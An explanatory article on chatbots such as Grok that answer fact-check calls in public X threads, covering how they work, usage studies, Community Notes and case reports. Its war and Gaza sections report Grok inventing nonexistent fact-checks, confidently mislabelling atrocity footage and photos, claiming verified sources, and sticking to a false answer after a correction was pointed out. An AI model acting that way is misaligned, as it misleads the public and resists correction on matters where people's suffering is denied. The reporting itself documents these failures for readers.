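# Chatbots that settle factual disputes in public arguments on social media

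## How a chatbot comes to answer in a public argument

An in-thread chatbot is an AI program with its own social media account. Any user can tag that account in a public conversation, and the chatbot replies there, where others can read its answer. The best-known is Grok, on X (formerly Twitter), where the AI search company Perplexity also runs one. People ask these bots all kinds of questions, but the typical use is in an argument, when someone posts a claim and a doubter replies, "@grok is this true?" That question was the most common message to Grok in its first six months in X's threads, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests to the two bots between February and September 2025.

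A call is a post that tags the chatbot and asks it for something. The post that the caller wants judged is the queried post, and the chatbot's judgment is its verdict. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) sorted verdicts into true, false, mixed and declined.

Most assistants on social media answer in private. Meta AI on Instagram, for instance, talks to one user at a time. In one exception, in April 2024, Meta AI reportedly posted in a New York parents' group on Facebook that it had a gifted, disabled child (DW, *Fact check*, 2025). *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) treats X as structurally different because the AI's answers there become part of the public discussion. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) explains that X users can also click a button at the top of a post to open a chat window that only they see, while tagging Grok produces a public reply.

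Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) point out in *@GrokSet* that people in a public thread are also managing how they look to everyone else, which gives them reasons to perform that they lack in a private chat. The Quint, an Indian news site, described one such thread, in which a woman had posted figures from a 2024 survey of rural schooling. A user tagged Grok to fact-check her, and when the reply seemed to back her ("no agenda, just numbers talking"), she posted a screenshot of it in her defence. Another user then asked Perplexity about the dispute.

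### From tag to reply

When a post says that a bridge has collapsed and a doubter replies "@grok is this true?", the chatbot has to work out what "this" refers to from the reply's place in the thread. Bobek and colleagues found that a call to the chatbot may open a thread of its own, answer a thread's opening post, or answer a post further down. The last case is awkward because the queried post is itself a reply and may make little sense without the posts it was answering.

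The operator's software then combines the queried post, part of the surrounding thread, the call, and a system prompt into the model's input. The model can use only this input, what it learned in training, and what it can look up. If a post's meaning depends on a joke or an earlier concession outside the part of the thread it receives, the model cannot take that into account. Mei and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they gave a different model, Google's Gemini, up to four posts from each thread and asked it to classify the call. Gemini put many vague calls under "Other", but the researchers could label them after reading the whole thread on X.

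A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the operator that the model reads before every user message. The Verge's May 2025 article *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quoted the one that xAI, the company that built Grok, wrote for tagged replies, which included the line "You are extremely skeptical." Such instructions apply to every answer, and nobody in the thread sees them. They can also make the model more susceptible to the influence of earlier posts. In July 2025 xAI traced a run of offensive replies partly to an instruction to match the tone of the post and another that began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to the company's account, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), these lines led the bot to reinforce leanings that users had already brought out, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

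xAI put its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the published text is an uncertain guide to what the bot is running. One of the lines that xAI blamed in July 2025 had never appeared there, Willison noted, and the company was updating the files by hand. In September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as xAI had by then renamed itself, showed no change to the prompts since 18 November 2025. Perhaps the instructions stood still for ten months, or perhaps the public copy fell behind.

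The chatbot next searches the web or the platform for material to base its answer on, a step called retrieval. A language model's training ends at some date, so without a search it would have no information about a bridge that fell this morning. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial repost of the instructions for Grok's chat assistant, describes tools for this step. One searches X by meaning and returns ten posts by default, with optional limits on dates and authors. Another fetches a post together with the posts above it and the replies below. The bot that users tag in posts has its own prompt and may not have the same tools.

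Retrieval lets the bot comment on events as they unfold, but its answer then depends on what people have written so far. In the first hour after an event, that may be little more than other posts on X, some of them repeating the disputed claim. The bot cannot phone a witness or read a document that isn't online. xAI gave an example, which Willison recorded. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, so it searched the internet and came back with a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Tommaso Canetta of the Italian fact-checking project Pagella Politica told DW that if the sources are poor, the answers will most likely be poor too.

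Finally, the model writes a reply and the bot's account posts it under the call, typically within seconds, according to Wack and Warren. Nobody reviews it first. The reply is only a few sentences long and has to fit the verdict, the reasons and any doubt. It often omits the evidence. Wack and Warren had another model, Claude, classify Grok's answers from early 2026, and only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no support. Onlookers therefore usually can't retrace the search behind the conclusion.

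Users can ask follow-up questions, which is one way to get more out of a short format. In a thread that Migliarini and colleagues reprint, a user asked Grok about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative. The reply cited the CDC, the US public health agency, and mentioned that some studies had found a possible interaction with methylmercury. The user asked whether people have methylmercury in their bodies, then turned from the chemical to the source of the first answer and asked whether the CDC is reliable.

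A chatbot generates a new answer for each request, so two people who ask about the same post may get different answers. Their requests may be worded differently or appear at different points in the thread, and a later search can find material that was not available earlier. Even with identical input, the answer can vary because a language model normally picks each word with some randomness. The user's manner may also matter. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, observed that Grok almost always mimics the user's tone and language. Repeat requests are common enough that researchers need a rule for handling them. Wack and Warren's final sample had 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts, and they gave each post the first true or false verdict that Grok had returned on it.

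Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that called it between August and November 2025. When they went back after 48 hours, they could retrieve only 85% of those replies. In most of the missing cases they checked, the post that called Grok was gone too.

### Who may ask, and who owns the answer

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and opened it to X users without a paid subscription in December 2024, DW reports. Bobek and colleagues date its arrival in X's threads to 7 March 2025. Perplexity's bot was answering tags on X in the same period. In early August 2025, according to Mei and colleagues, xAI made tagging available to every X user, with tighter limits for those who did not pay; it did not disclose what the limits were.

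On 12 March 2026 X restricted "Ask Grok" to paying subscribers, as Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) reported. Landymore wrote in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* that free users who tagged the bot got a message saying the feature was for Premium and Premium+ subscribers. X has since relaxed the rule. Wack and Warren write that by October 2026, at times of high demand, Grok was replying only to Premium subscribers, which implies that others could get an answer at quieter times. Users who have not paid are therefore most likely to get no answer during breaking news, when many people want to check the same event.

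The subscriptions changed that month. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) announced a bundle of Grok, X and the coding tool Cursor. The free tier includes limited daily access to Grok, and paid tiers cost from $8 to $200 a month. The announcement describes how usage counts in the Grok apps and X's Grok tab, but does not mention tags in threads.

SpaceXSI is the third name in a year for the business behind Grok. X merged with xAI, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, then bought the combined firm (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). The purchase took place on 2 February 2026, and SpaceX listed on the stock market on 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). In July, xAI became SpaceXAI (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). In October, Musk announced the switch to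 SpaceXSI after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026).

SpaceX's AI arm includes both X and Grok, Semafor reported from the company's prospectus, and Axios put Musk's share of the voting power at 85.1%. One company, under one person's control, therefore runs both the platform where the argument takes place and the bot that people ask to judge it, while Perplexity has no such control over the platform. The company can also give Grok material that outsiders lack. Mei and colleagues note that xAI supplied the model with X's own data both in training and when it answers.

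The model behind the account has changed too. Renault and colleagues compared Grok-3's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, while Grok-4 was the current version when Mei and colleagues collected their threads in autumn 2025. It is unclear which version answers tags at the end of 2026. Someone reading a thread sees only the account name, so replies from different years can seem to come from the same model.

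### The slower ways of checking a post

Before chatbots, professionals or a crowd checked doubtful claims on social media. A professional fact-checker picks a claim, traces where it came from, looks for records and people who would know, and publishes an article, often with a rating such as "mostly false". Bobek and colleagues say these articles are generally accurate but too slow and too few for the volume of material online. Fact-checkers also seldom pick claims that turn out to be true. Wack and Warren cite an earlier count in which "true" or "mostly true" verdicts made up 11% of the articles at PolitiFact and 29% at Snopes, two American fact-checking sites.

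X relies on a crowd of contributors to fact-check posts. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Musk laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking after buying Twitter in 2022 and turned to Community Notes. A Community Note is a short correction or piece of context that a volunteer proposes for a post. Since September 2025, AI accounts may also write them. Any X user who meets the enrolment threshold can become a contributor. The writer marks the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why and adds links. Other contributors then rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful".

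A simple majority of "Helpful" ratings would let the larger political camp decide, so X uses a statistical method called matrix factorization. In outline, it treats each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program estimates all these quantities from the ratings alone, without labels for who is on the left or the right. If only people of one outlook like a note, the last term accounts for their favorable ratings and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If people who usually disagree both like it, shared outlook cannot explain the ratings, and the helpfulness score rises. A note that scores high enough earns the status "Helpful" and becomes a displayed note, which X shows under the post.

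Until that point, ordinary readers are not supposed to see it, but they sometimes do. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, an AI-written note about the "No Kings" protests in the United States spread a false claim through screenshots before contributors had finished rating it.

X displays a Community Note only if it calls the post potentially misleading. It shows notes defending accurate posts to other raters as extra information, but never under the posts themselves, however many raters agree with them. X stopped assigning a status to such notes in March 2022, after finding that raters often thought the posts did not need a note. Wack and Warren explain that X resumed scoring them later that year but did not make them eligible for "Helpful" status. X says in its documentation that it plans to change this. For now, Community Notes cannot publicly confirm an accurate post, but Grok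 can do so within seconds of a user asking.

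## Records of use show who calls the chatbot, for what, and who sees the answer

Calls and replies on X are public posts, so researchers can collect them in bulk. Mei and colleagues collected 500 of Grok's English-language replies a day through X's developer interface, spread over the hours to match the previous week's traffic. With each reply they fetched the call, the queried post and the post that opened the thread. Bobek and colleagues searched for replies minute by minute and kept the cases where they could retrieve both the call and the reply. Migliarini and colleagues gathered whole threads through a commercial data service. Renault, Mosleh and Rand tried to find every English-language fact-check request to Grok and Perplexity, while Wack and Warren took a tenth of the calls that contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true". Paisana, Couraceiro and colleagues (2026) had the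 smallest collection and read it most closely. For *'Grok, is this true?'*, they had three people code every call they found under posts by Portuguese parties and party leaders before the election of May 2025.

| Study | Period | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | 15 August to 17 November 2025 | 41,735 exchanges, English only |
| Bobek and colleagues | 7 March to 28 May 2025 | 169,137 pairs of call and reply, all languages |
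| Migliarini and colleagues | March to early October 2025 | 182,707 threads with 1,098,394 posts, all languages |
| Renault and colleagues | February to September 2025 | About 1.6 million fact-check requests to two bots, English only |
| Wack and Warren | January and February 2026 | 47,899 calls with set English phrases |
| Paisana and colleagues | 7 March to 18 May 2025 | 525 calls under Portuguese politicians' posts |

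The Renault count has changed with each version of the preprint. Indicator reported almost 1.4 million requests from a draft in January 2026, and the February version of *@Grok Is This True?* had 1,671,841. The September version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, has 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren. That is 7% fewer than in February for the same bots and months, so the researchers probably tightened their rule for what counts as a request.

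English-only collections miss about half of the calls to Grok. In one week of September 2025, Mei and colleagues found that 51% of calls were in English, 6% in Spanish and 4% each in Japanese and Portuguese. Samples built from Grok's replies also leave out users who got no reply. Mei and colleagues report that Grok answered 62% of calls, but their hourly averages of 13,088 replies and 23,194 calls give 56%. Both figures can be right if the 62% is an average of hourly rates and Grok answered a smaller share of calls in busy hours, which may be when the most people are asking about a breaking story.

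### What callers ask for

A minority of calls are fact-checks. Mei and colleagues had Gemini sort exchanges into eleven categories, and an exchange could belong to several. General questions made up 51%, fact-checking 21.7%, requests to support the caller's argument 18.9%, and debates with Grok 13.5%. Bobek and colleagues gave each call only one label and classified 36.6% as information requests, 17.8% as verification and 12.5% as debate. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a much lower share of fact-check requests, 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

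These shares may differ so much because the studies counted requests differently. Mei and colleagues' figures imply about 44,000 English fact-checks a day in autumn 2025. The Renault total works out to roughly 7,000 a day, and the four phrases that Wack and Warren searched for turned up about 8,000 a day in early 2026. Use may have grown between spring and autumn, but growth alone seems unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. Renault and colleagues probably counted explicit requests, whereas a language model that reads the whole exchange also picks up looser ones, like "grok, do these numbers add up?" The Renault total of 1.6 million is best read as a minimum.

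People usually call the bot into an existing conversation. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of calls were in replies. The share was about 94% in Mei and colleagues' later, English-only sample, where half of all calls came deeper in the thread than a direct reply to the opening post. Fact-checks, debates and requests for support were more common deep in a thread, while people who tagged Grok in an opening post more often wanted an opinion or something creative.

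Politics was the subject of 37% of the conversations in Mei and colleagues' sample and 38% in Bobek and colleagues', where entertainment accounted for 35.5%. The ten largest topics that Migliarini and colleagues found included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, Turkish-Kurdish relations and vaccine safety. Some of the questions have no factual answer. One user asked Grok to choose among three Nigerian presidential candidates on competence, capacity and credibility, and it gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge".

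When people ask for a check, they usually want to know whether a stated fact is true. Wack and Warren found this kind of dispute in 89.8% of the answered calls they coded. Another 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic, and 4.6% were about whether a quotation was genuine.

### Judge, ally or opponent

It is hard to tell from the wording of a call what the caller hopes to do with the answer, so Mei and colleagues went back and read 1,002 exchanges in their full threads. Two of the researchers noted how the user and Grok behaved, what the user seemed to expect, what was happening in the thread and what purpose the exchange served there. They grouped their notes into ten roles, four of which cover most of the use.

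Grok acts as an oracle when it simply answers a user's question, such as what a song is called or why the polar ice caps have not already melted. It acts as an advocate when it supports one side of an argument. These requests often begin "isn't it the case that", and one user repeatedly asked for ten more names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, using the lists to build an argument. Grok becomes an adversary when a user disputes what it has written, perhaps because it sided with someone else in the thread. It usually maintained its position, though it apologized when it concluded that it had relied on a biased source. It acts as a truth arbiter when it decides a question that several people contest. For example, users asked whether Donald Trump had died in office, as rumored, and whether there was a "white genocide" in South Africa.

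A newer Gemini model then assigned a single role to each of the 41,735 exchanges. Oracle was the most common at 34.6%, followed by advocate at 19.4%, adversary at 12.2% and truth arbiter at 11.2%. Six less common roles, including creative partner and stooge (a mouthpiece for Musk or the mainstream media), made up the rest.

To test the model's labels, the researchers coded 99 exchanges themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two coders always agree. Two human coders reached 0.72 with each other, and the model reached 0.76 against the human labels, so it was about as consistent as a second person would have been. When people disagreed, it was often about tone, which can make the two largest roles, oracle and advocate, hard to tell apart. Someone who asks how many migrants a government deported may be curious, which makes Grok an oracle,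 or may want support for an argument, which makes it an advocate.

Each exchange gets only one label per scheme, which also explains why fact-checking accounts for 21.7% of uses but the truth arbiter for only 11.2% of roles. If a user asks for a check to beat an opponent, the exchange can count as fact-checking among the uses and as advocacy among the roles. The advocate, adversary and truth arbiter roles together cover 42.8% of exchanges. People treated Grok mainly as a judge in only about a quarter of those, and in the rest they mainly recruited it or argued with it.

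### The callers

In the sample that Bobek and colleagues collected, 76.8% of users called Grok once and 1.46% called it five times or more. They conclude that many people try the bot and few use it intensively. The sample supports the first claim but cannot establish the second, because it includes only some of each person's calls. If everyone had called Grok exactly five times and the sample had included one call in ten, about 80% of the users in it would have appeared only once. The real sampling rate is unknown, but repeat use must be more common than it appears in the sample.

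Debate made up 18.6% of calls from the repeat callers the sample caught, compared with 10.3% of calls from people who appeared once. Verification made up 15% of the repeat callers' calls, compared with 20.2% for the others. People who like to argue may come back more often, or an answer from the bot may lead people to argue with it.

Callers tend to be experienced users with small followings. Among the 31,111 accounts that Mei and colleagues looked up, the median number of followers was 184 and the median number of posts was 4,884. The researchers grouped callers by how they describe themselves in their profiles. Grok had the role of advocate in about 31% of exchanges with the two most political groups, one of which centered on patriotism and conservatism, compared with 19.4% of exchanges overall. The conservative group was also among the three groups most likely to treat Grok as an adversary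 and the three most likely to treat it as a stooge.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true for Perplexity. Wack and Warren note that the paper's September 2026 version reports the same split. If Republicans simply used X more, they should outnumber Democrats among the callers of both bots, so the platform's make-up cannot be the whole explanation. At least some people seem to pick the bot they expect to suit them. But people who call Grok don't necessarily trust it, since some conservatives quarrel with it.

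Supporters of both parties, including Republicans themselves, asked for checks more often on posts by Republicans. This could be partly because Republicans' posts were more numerous or more visible on X in 2025, in which case the pattern would be weak evidence of whom people doubt.

All of these collections end before March 2026, when X began letting only subscribers call the chatbot. About 20% of the callers in Mei and colleagues' sample had verified accounts, and verification on X mostly comes with a paid subscription. The rule would therefore have shut out roughly four in five of the people described here. X has since loosened the restriction, but the people calling the chatbot in late 2026 may well differ from those in these collections.

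### How many callers want to know

Someone who types "@grok is this true?" may be unsure, or may already be sure and want to make the poster look foolish. Wack and Warren tried to tell the two apart by having Claude, Anthropic's model, read each call alongside the post it asked about, but not Grok's answer. Claude classified 24.4% of the calls as rhetorical or as containing no real question.

That figure covers all 47,899 calls. In the final sample, which leaves out calls under deleted posts and under replies, only 13.6% fell into those classes. Missing text could account for most of the difference, because the queried post was gone in 5,792 cases and Claude could label anything it could not classify as "other". If it gave all of those cases that label, the rate among the remaining calls would be 14%. So 13.6% is probably the better estimate for calls of this type, although Wack and Warren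 report a human check only of their coding of verdicts, not of sincerity.

Other studies give lower numbers, but they measured something else. Wack and Warren report that Renault and colleagues excluded roughly 5% of answers to fact-check requests as humorous. Bobek and colleagues labelled 9.9% of calls as humor, but they included calls for any purpose, such as requests to roast the caller. Neither measure would identify a user who asks a serious question and already knows the answer.

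In Portugal, Paisana and colleagues classed 47.2% of calls as innuendo, meaning questions that look neutral but hint at a judgment, such as one asking how a party leader could still win so many votes "after all the revelations". Another 12.8% were attempts to learn or verify something, 3% were humorous, and most of the rest were openly hostile. The researchers call one pattern "argumentation by proxy", in which the user words the call so that Grok delivers the attack, which lets the user avoid answering for it.

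These results don't contradict Wack and Warren's, because the two studies selected calls differently. The Portuguese team started from politicians' posts, where hostility is normal, and included every kind of call, whereas Wack and Warren started from phrases like "is this true", which loaded questions seldom contain. The Portuguese codebook even gives a plain "is this true?" as an example of a neutral call, while Claude could class the same words as mockery if the post was obvious satire.

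Calls to Grok also differed depending on whose posts they appeared under. Attempts to learn or verify made up 24.4% of calls under posts by André Ventura, who leads the far-right party Chega, but 4.5% under those of Mariana Mortágua of the Left Bloc. Of the only 41 calls under the Communist Party's posts, 65.9% used ideological stereotypes. Any estimate of how often people call Grok in good faith would therefore have to specify the wording of the calls and whose posts it covers.

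When someone calls the chatbot insincerely, its answer is still public, and other readers may have the doubt that the caller only pretended to have. The number of sincere callers is therefore a poor guide to how many people might use the answer, which depends on who sees it.

### Small audiences that add up

Few people see most of Grok's replies. Mei and colleagues checked each reply after 48 hours and found a median of 20 views, while the posts that opened the threads had a median of 39,304. Three quarters of the replies had no likes. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views in spring 2025 and concluded that the answers mainly serve the person who asked.

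This is partly because the call came late, a median of 7.8 hours after the opening post in Mei and colleagues' sample, when most readers had probably moved on. Callers also have far fewer followers than the people whose threads they join. The sampling method also skews the comparison with opening posts. The sample starts from Grok's replies, so a popular post that attracts many calls can enter it many times, which raises the median for opening posts.

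The mean was 147 views per reply, compared with a median of 20, because a few replies drew many views. Grok posted about 13,088 replies an hour, or 314,112 a day, which at 147 views each comes to roughly 46 million views a day. The half of replies with 20 views or fewer can account for at most 7% of that total.

The mean of 147 views comes from English replies that were still online after two days, but the hourly count covers all languages. The estimate of 46 million views therefore assumes that replies in Turkish or Hindi draw as many views as English ones. Counting only English replies, at 8,499 an hour, gives about 30 million. Both totals leave out views that arrive after 48 hours. They also count views rather than readers, so someone who scrolls past five of Grok's replies adds five to the count and may read none of them.

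Most of these replies are also not fact-checks. If fact-checks draw as many views as other replies, their 21.7% share would amount to about 6.5 million views of English fact-checks a day. The true number could be lower, because fact-checks tend to sit deep in threads, where fewer people look, or higher, because they may cluster under the most popular posts.

Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes in the threads that Migliarini and colleagues studied, about fifty times the 0.78 that Mei and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that the two studies sampled differently. Mei and colleagues sampled replies in proportion to when Grok posted them, while Migliarini and colleagues collected threads through an outside service and kept only those with at least two turns, which may have favored busy conversations. Their averages are therefore a poor guide to the typical reply, but they can still compare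 Grok with people in the same thread. Excluding opening posts, they estimate that a reply from Grok got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than one from a human.

Views per reply also understate how often readers may see a verdict under a famous post, where dozens of people can call the bot separately. Since March 2026 a public dashboard has listed the posts that drew the most English-language fact-check requests, with the number of requests, a representative reply from Grok and any Community Notes (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Who gets Grokked the most?*). Mantzarlis, who writes for Indicator, advises against relying on Grok for a single fast-moving story, but argues that a large number of requests is a useful signal whatever the bot replies, because it points to a post that may contain viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. The second possibility deserves as much weight as the first, because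 when Grok gave a clear verdict on the posts that Wack and Warren collected, it judged about half of them true.

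## Case reports of wrong and contradictory answers in wars and elections

When hundreds of people ask Grok about the same post, anyone can compare its answers. Journalists and fact-checkers have done this mostly in wartime, when fake footage is plentiful and more people ask. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran, mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Five days later, Musk urged people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post".

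The most detailed of these reports, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, covers four days in June 2025, when Israel and Iran had just begun fighting. The lab, which investigates disinformation, gathered Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish and used a language model to identify nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half dealt with fact-checking, such as whether a video was old or AI-generated, or whether anyone had confirmed a claim.

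### A fake airport and 312 replies

After Iran fired back at Israel, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, presented it as Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, and challenged people to check it with Grok. The video drew more than 6.8 million views. When the uploader tagged Grok, it called the video "likely fabricated". Other users kept asking, and DFRLab counted 353 calls to Grok and 312 replies.

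Grok's replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. In some, Grok denied that strikes had destroyed the airport, and in others it said the airport was damaged. In a few, it attributed the damage to a Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion on 4 May. Elsewhere it placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran and claimed that the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

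Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The share was 34% with the replies that accepted the damage but named another airport. Suppose two people tag Grok separately and each reply has a 31% chance of confirming the claim. They get conflicting answers if the first reply confirms it and the second does not, or the other way round:

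0.31 × 0.69 + 0.69 × 0.31 ≈ 0.43

About 43% of such pairs would therefore get conflicting answers, and in another 10% both people would get a false confirmation. If ten people ask the bot, the chance that at least one gets a confirmation is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 98%. Someone who wants the bot's backing can usually find it by scrolling through the replies to a busy post.

The calculation assumes that the replies were independent of each other. Grok's answers reversed within a single minute, which suggests that it was not wrong for an hour and then right from then on. In that case, two people asking at the same moment would have received the same answer. The calculation also groups together all replies that did not confirm the claim, although some rejected the video and others offered a different explanation for it.

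Grok's correct answer to the uploader did not carry over to its replies to users who asked later, but its accuracy improved after a Community Note appeared. X does not publish when a note goes on display, but the earliest screenshot of this one dates from 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time, and Grok began citing it at 2:40. It cited the note as evidence in 67 replies, more than a fifth of its total under the post. The close timing makes the note a likelier cause of the improvement than any new reporting. A few replies still described the video as real.

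### Grok and Community Notes

In the airport case, Grok did best after volunteers had checked the facts, but it has not always used their notes so well. In October 2025 the American news channel MSNBC showed current aerial footage of a protest, which people on X claimed was from 2017. Grok's answers supported that claim for most of a week. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* recounts that Grok cited "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist and a proposed Community Note that raters had not approved. Several politicians accused MSNBC of lying, including Senator Ted Cruz, who later deleted his post.

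In March 2026, Grok made the opposite error with a genuine video from Tehran, which showed rows of flames along a boulevard where Israeli strikes had set fire to drainage canals. Grok told users that the video came from the Skirball Fire, a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles freeway. Users posted footage of that fire for comparison. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, then told Grok to revise its answer in line with the Community Note. In a reply quoted by RTÉ, Grok said it had checked its sources again and repeated that the clip matched the California fire. It attributed the Persian signs in the video to editing.

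So Grok has relied on a displayed Community Note, relied on a note that raters had not approved, and rejected a note that was correct. xAI changed the model between the first case and the last, which may explain part of the difference. A Community Note mentioned in Grok's reply is worth checking, because X may not display it.

### When a real event makes a fake look real

Another AI-generated video from June 2025 showed buildings in Tel Aviv collapsing after an Iranian strike. Grok repeatedly told users that the video appeared to be real, citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. DFRLab points out that the reporting was sound. Iranian missiles had hit the city, but the articles were about the attack, not this video. Grok used them as evidence that the footage was real, though they showed only that such a scene was possible.

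Grok made the same mistake on 8 March 2026, when a Turkish-language account showed a burning building and said it was in Tel Aviv. The building was in Glasgow, where a fire had broken out at Central Station. Grok described firefighters at work in Tel Aviv and called the scene consistent with reports of falling missile debris. It later dated the fire to 2024 but still placed it in Tel Aviv, according to RTÉ, and the first reply has since disappeared from X.

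Good retrieval does not prevent this kind of error and may make it more likely. When the chatbot finds many reports of missile strikes, any picture of a missile strike seems more plausible. To check the picture, someone has to find out where and when it first appeared, or match what it shows to a known place.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm in wars, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children. A video of the damaged building and the crowd outside soon reached X, where a user asked Grok exactly when and where it was filmed.

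Grok answered that the video was from Peshawar in Pakistan and showed the aftermath of the Taliban's attack on the Army Public School on 16 December 2014. Chandra (2026) reported the rest of the exchange in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. When another user asked for proof, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When someone pointed this out, Grok replied that the two were identical, citing the crowds, smoke, debris and a silver car, and said there had been no strike on an Iranian school.

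Grok told other users that the video came from Kabul, where the armed group ISIS-K attacked the Sayed Al-Shuhada school in May 2021. It also said in those replies that news of the Minab strike came only from Iranian state media. Later it told others that the footage was from Minab after all and matched the day's events "100%". All three answers appeared within about a day, and Grok expressed no more doubt about the wrong ones than about the right one. When users accused it of lying, it said it was "just updating on verification".

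The third answer was correct, and confirming it did not require trusting Iranian state media. Nilo Tabrizy, an investigative reporter, matched the building to coordinates in Minab, and DW confirmed that the video was authentic and that footage from Peshawar looks entirely different. According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, European public broadcasters worked together to locate the school, which stands near two Revolutionary Guard buildings whose Farsi signs are visible in the material they used.

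The features that Grok listed as proof would fit the aftermath of almost any attack on a school, except perhaps for the silver car. Peshawar and Kabul have years of coverage online, while Minab had a few hours' worth. A system that looks for the best-documented event matching a description will therefore tend to choose an old one. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organization, similarly explained in ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* that Grok guesses a picture's content partly from the words of the question, rather than examining the picture as an investigator would.

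Prateek Waghre, a technology policy researcher whom Chandra quotes, argues that chatbots cannot supply reliable facts in a crisis when none exist yet. That explains only some of the errors here, because Tabrizy posted the coordinates on X on the day of the strike, and Grok searches X.

Other posts on X probably made Grok's errors worse. Some users were already claiming that the strike had never happened and that the footage was propaganda. VerificaRTVE, the fact-checking team of Spain's public broadcaster, found that Grok repeated the Kabul claim for hours and called news reports a hoax, while accepting posts from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence. Users then cited Grok's answer against the broadcasters. It is unclear whether the false locations started with users or with Grok, but once both were repeating them, Grok could find each new post in its next search.

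When mourners buried the children a few days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) describe how some Iranian opposition accounts abroad called the photograph AI-generated, and how later checks confirmed it was authentic. ASL19 found that Grok told users the graves were in Jakarta, Indonesia, and gave a different explanation elsewhere.

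### Why the correction reaches fewer people

The Spanish news agency EFE posted a video from Minab, and Grok told users that it was an old clip from Kabul. EFE's journalists complained publicly. A column in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) repeated their complaint that the damage was already done, because the correction did not go viral and the wrong answer kept circulating. The agency's protest also drew many insults.

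The column gives no view counts, so the size of the gap is unknown, but the way Grok answers makes a gap likely. If Grok changes its verdict, the new one appears as a reply to whoever asks next, and people who read or copied the old one get no notice. Screenshots of the old reply remain even if the reply itself disappears. A news outlet can put a correction on the article that contained the mistake, as DW did in August 2025 when it added a dated note to a fact-check of Grok in which it had misspelled a photographer's name.

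Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false claim about an atrocity can do harm even if it is later debunked, because an "interval of doubt" is enough. They are writing about propagandists, who want that interval, but Grok can produce one without anyone planning it. This most affects people who ask in the first hours, while a story is spreading and before Grok consistently gives the right answer.

### Photographs of hungry children in Gaza

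On 26 July 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl begging for food at a community kitchen in Gaza City. Newspapers around the world put the photo on their front pages. When an X account with nearly two million followers shared it, a user asked Grok to check it. Grok answered that the photo showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State near Mount Sinjar in Iraq on 10 August 2014.

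DW used a reverse image search to look for other copies of the photo online, which led to the AP. The photo belonged to a set of eleven from the same kitchen, and a further picture showed the girl from another angle. Many users on X had repeated Grok's answer and dismissed the photo as a lie. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, also traced the false claim to people who were relying on Grok.

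The error happened again under a post by Senator Bernie Sanders, who had shared pictures of a malnourished child and his mother. When a user asked what year they were from, Grok replied that they were taken in 2016 in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, and it gave the same answer in French. The pictures actually showed Naima Abu Ful and her two-year-old son Yazan at home in a Gaza refugee camp on 23 July 2025. In August, Grok identified a news agency photo of Mariam Dawwas, a nine-year-old in Gaza City, as a Yemeni child in 2018. A French lawmaker who had shared the photo was publicly accused of spreading disinformation. RTÉ reports that Grok told users who challenged it that it based its answers on verified sources, then repeated the error the next day.

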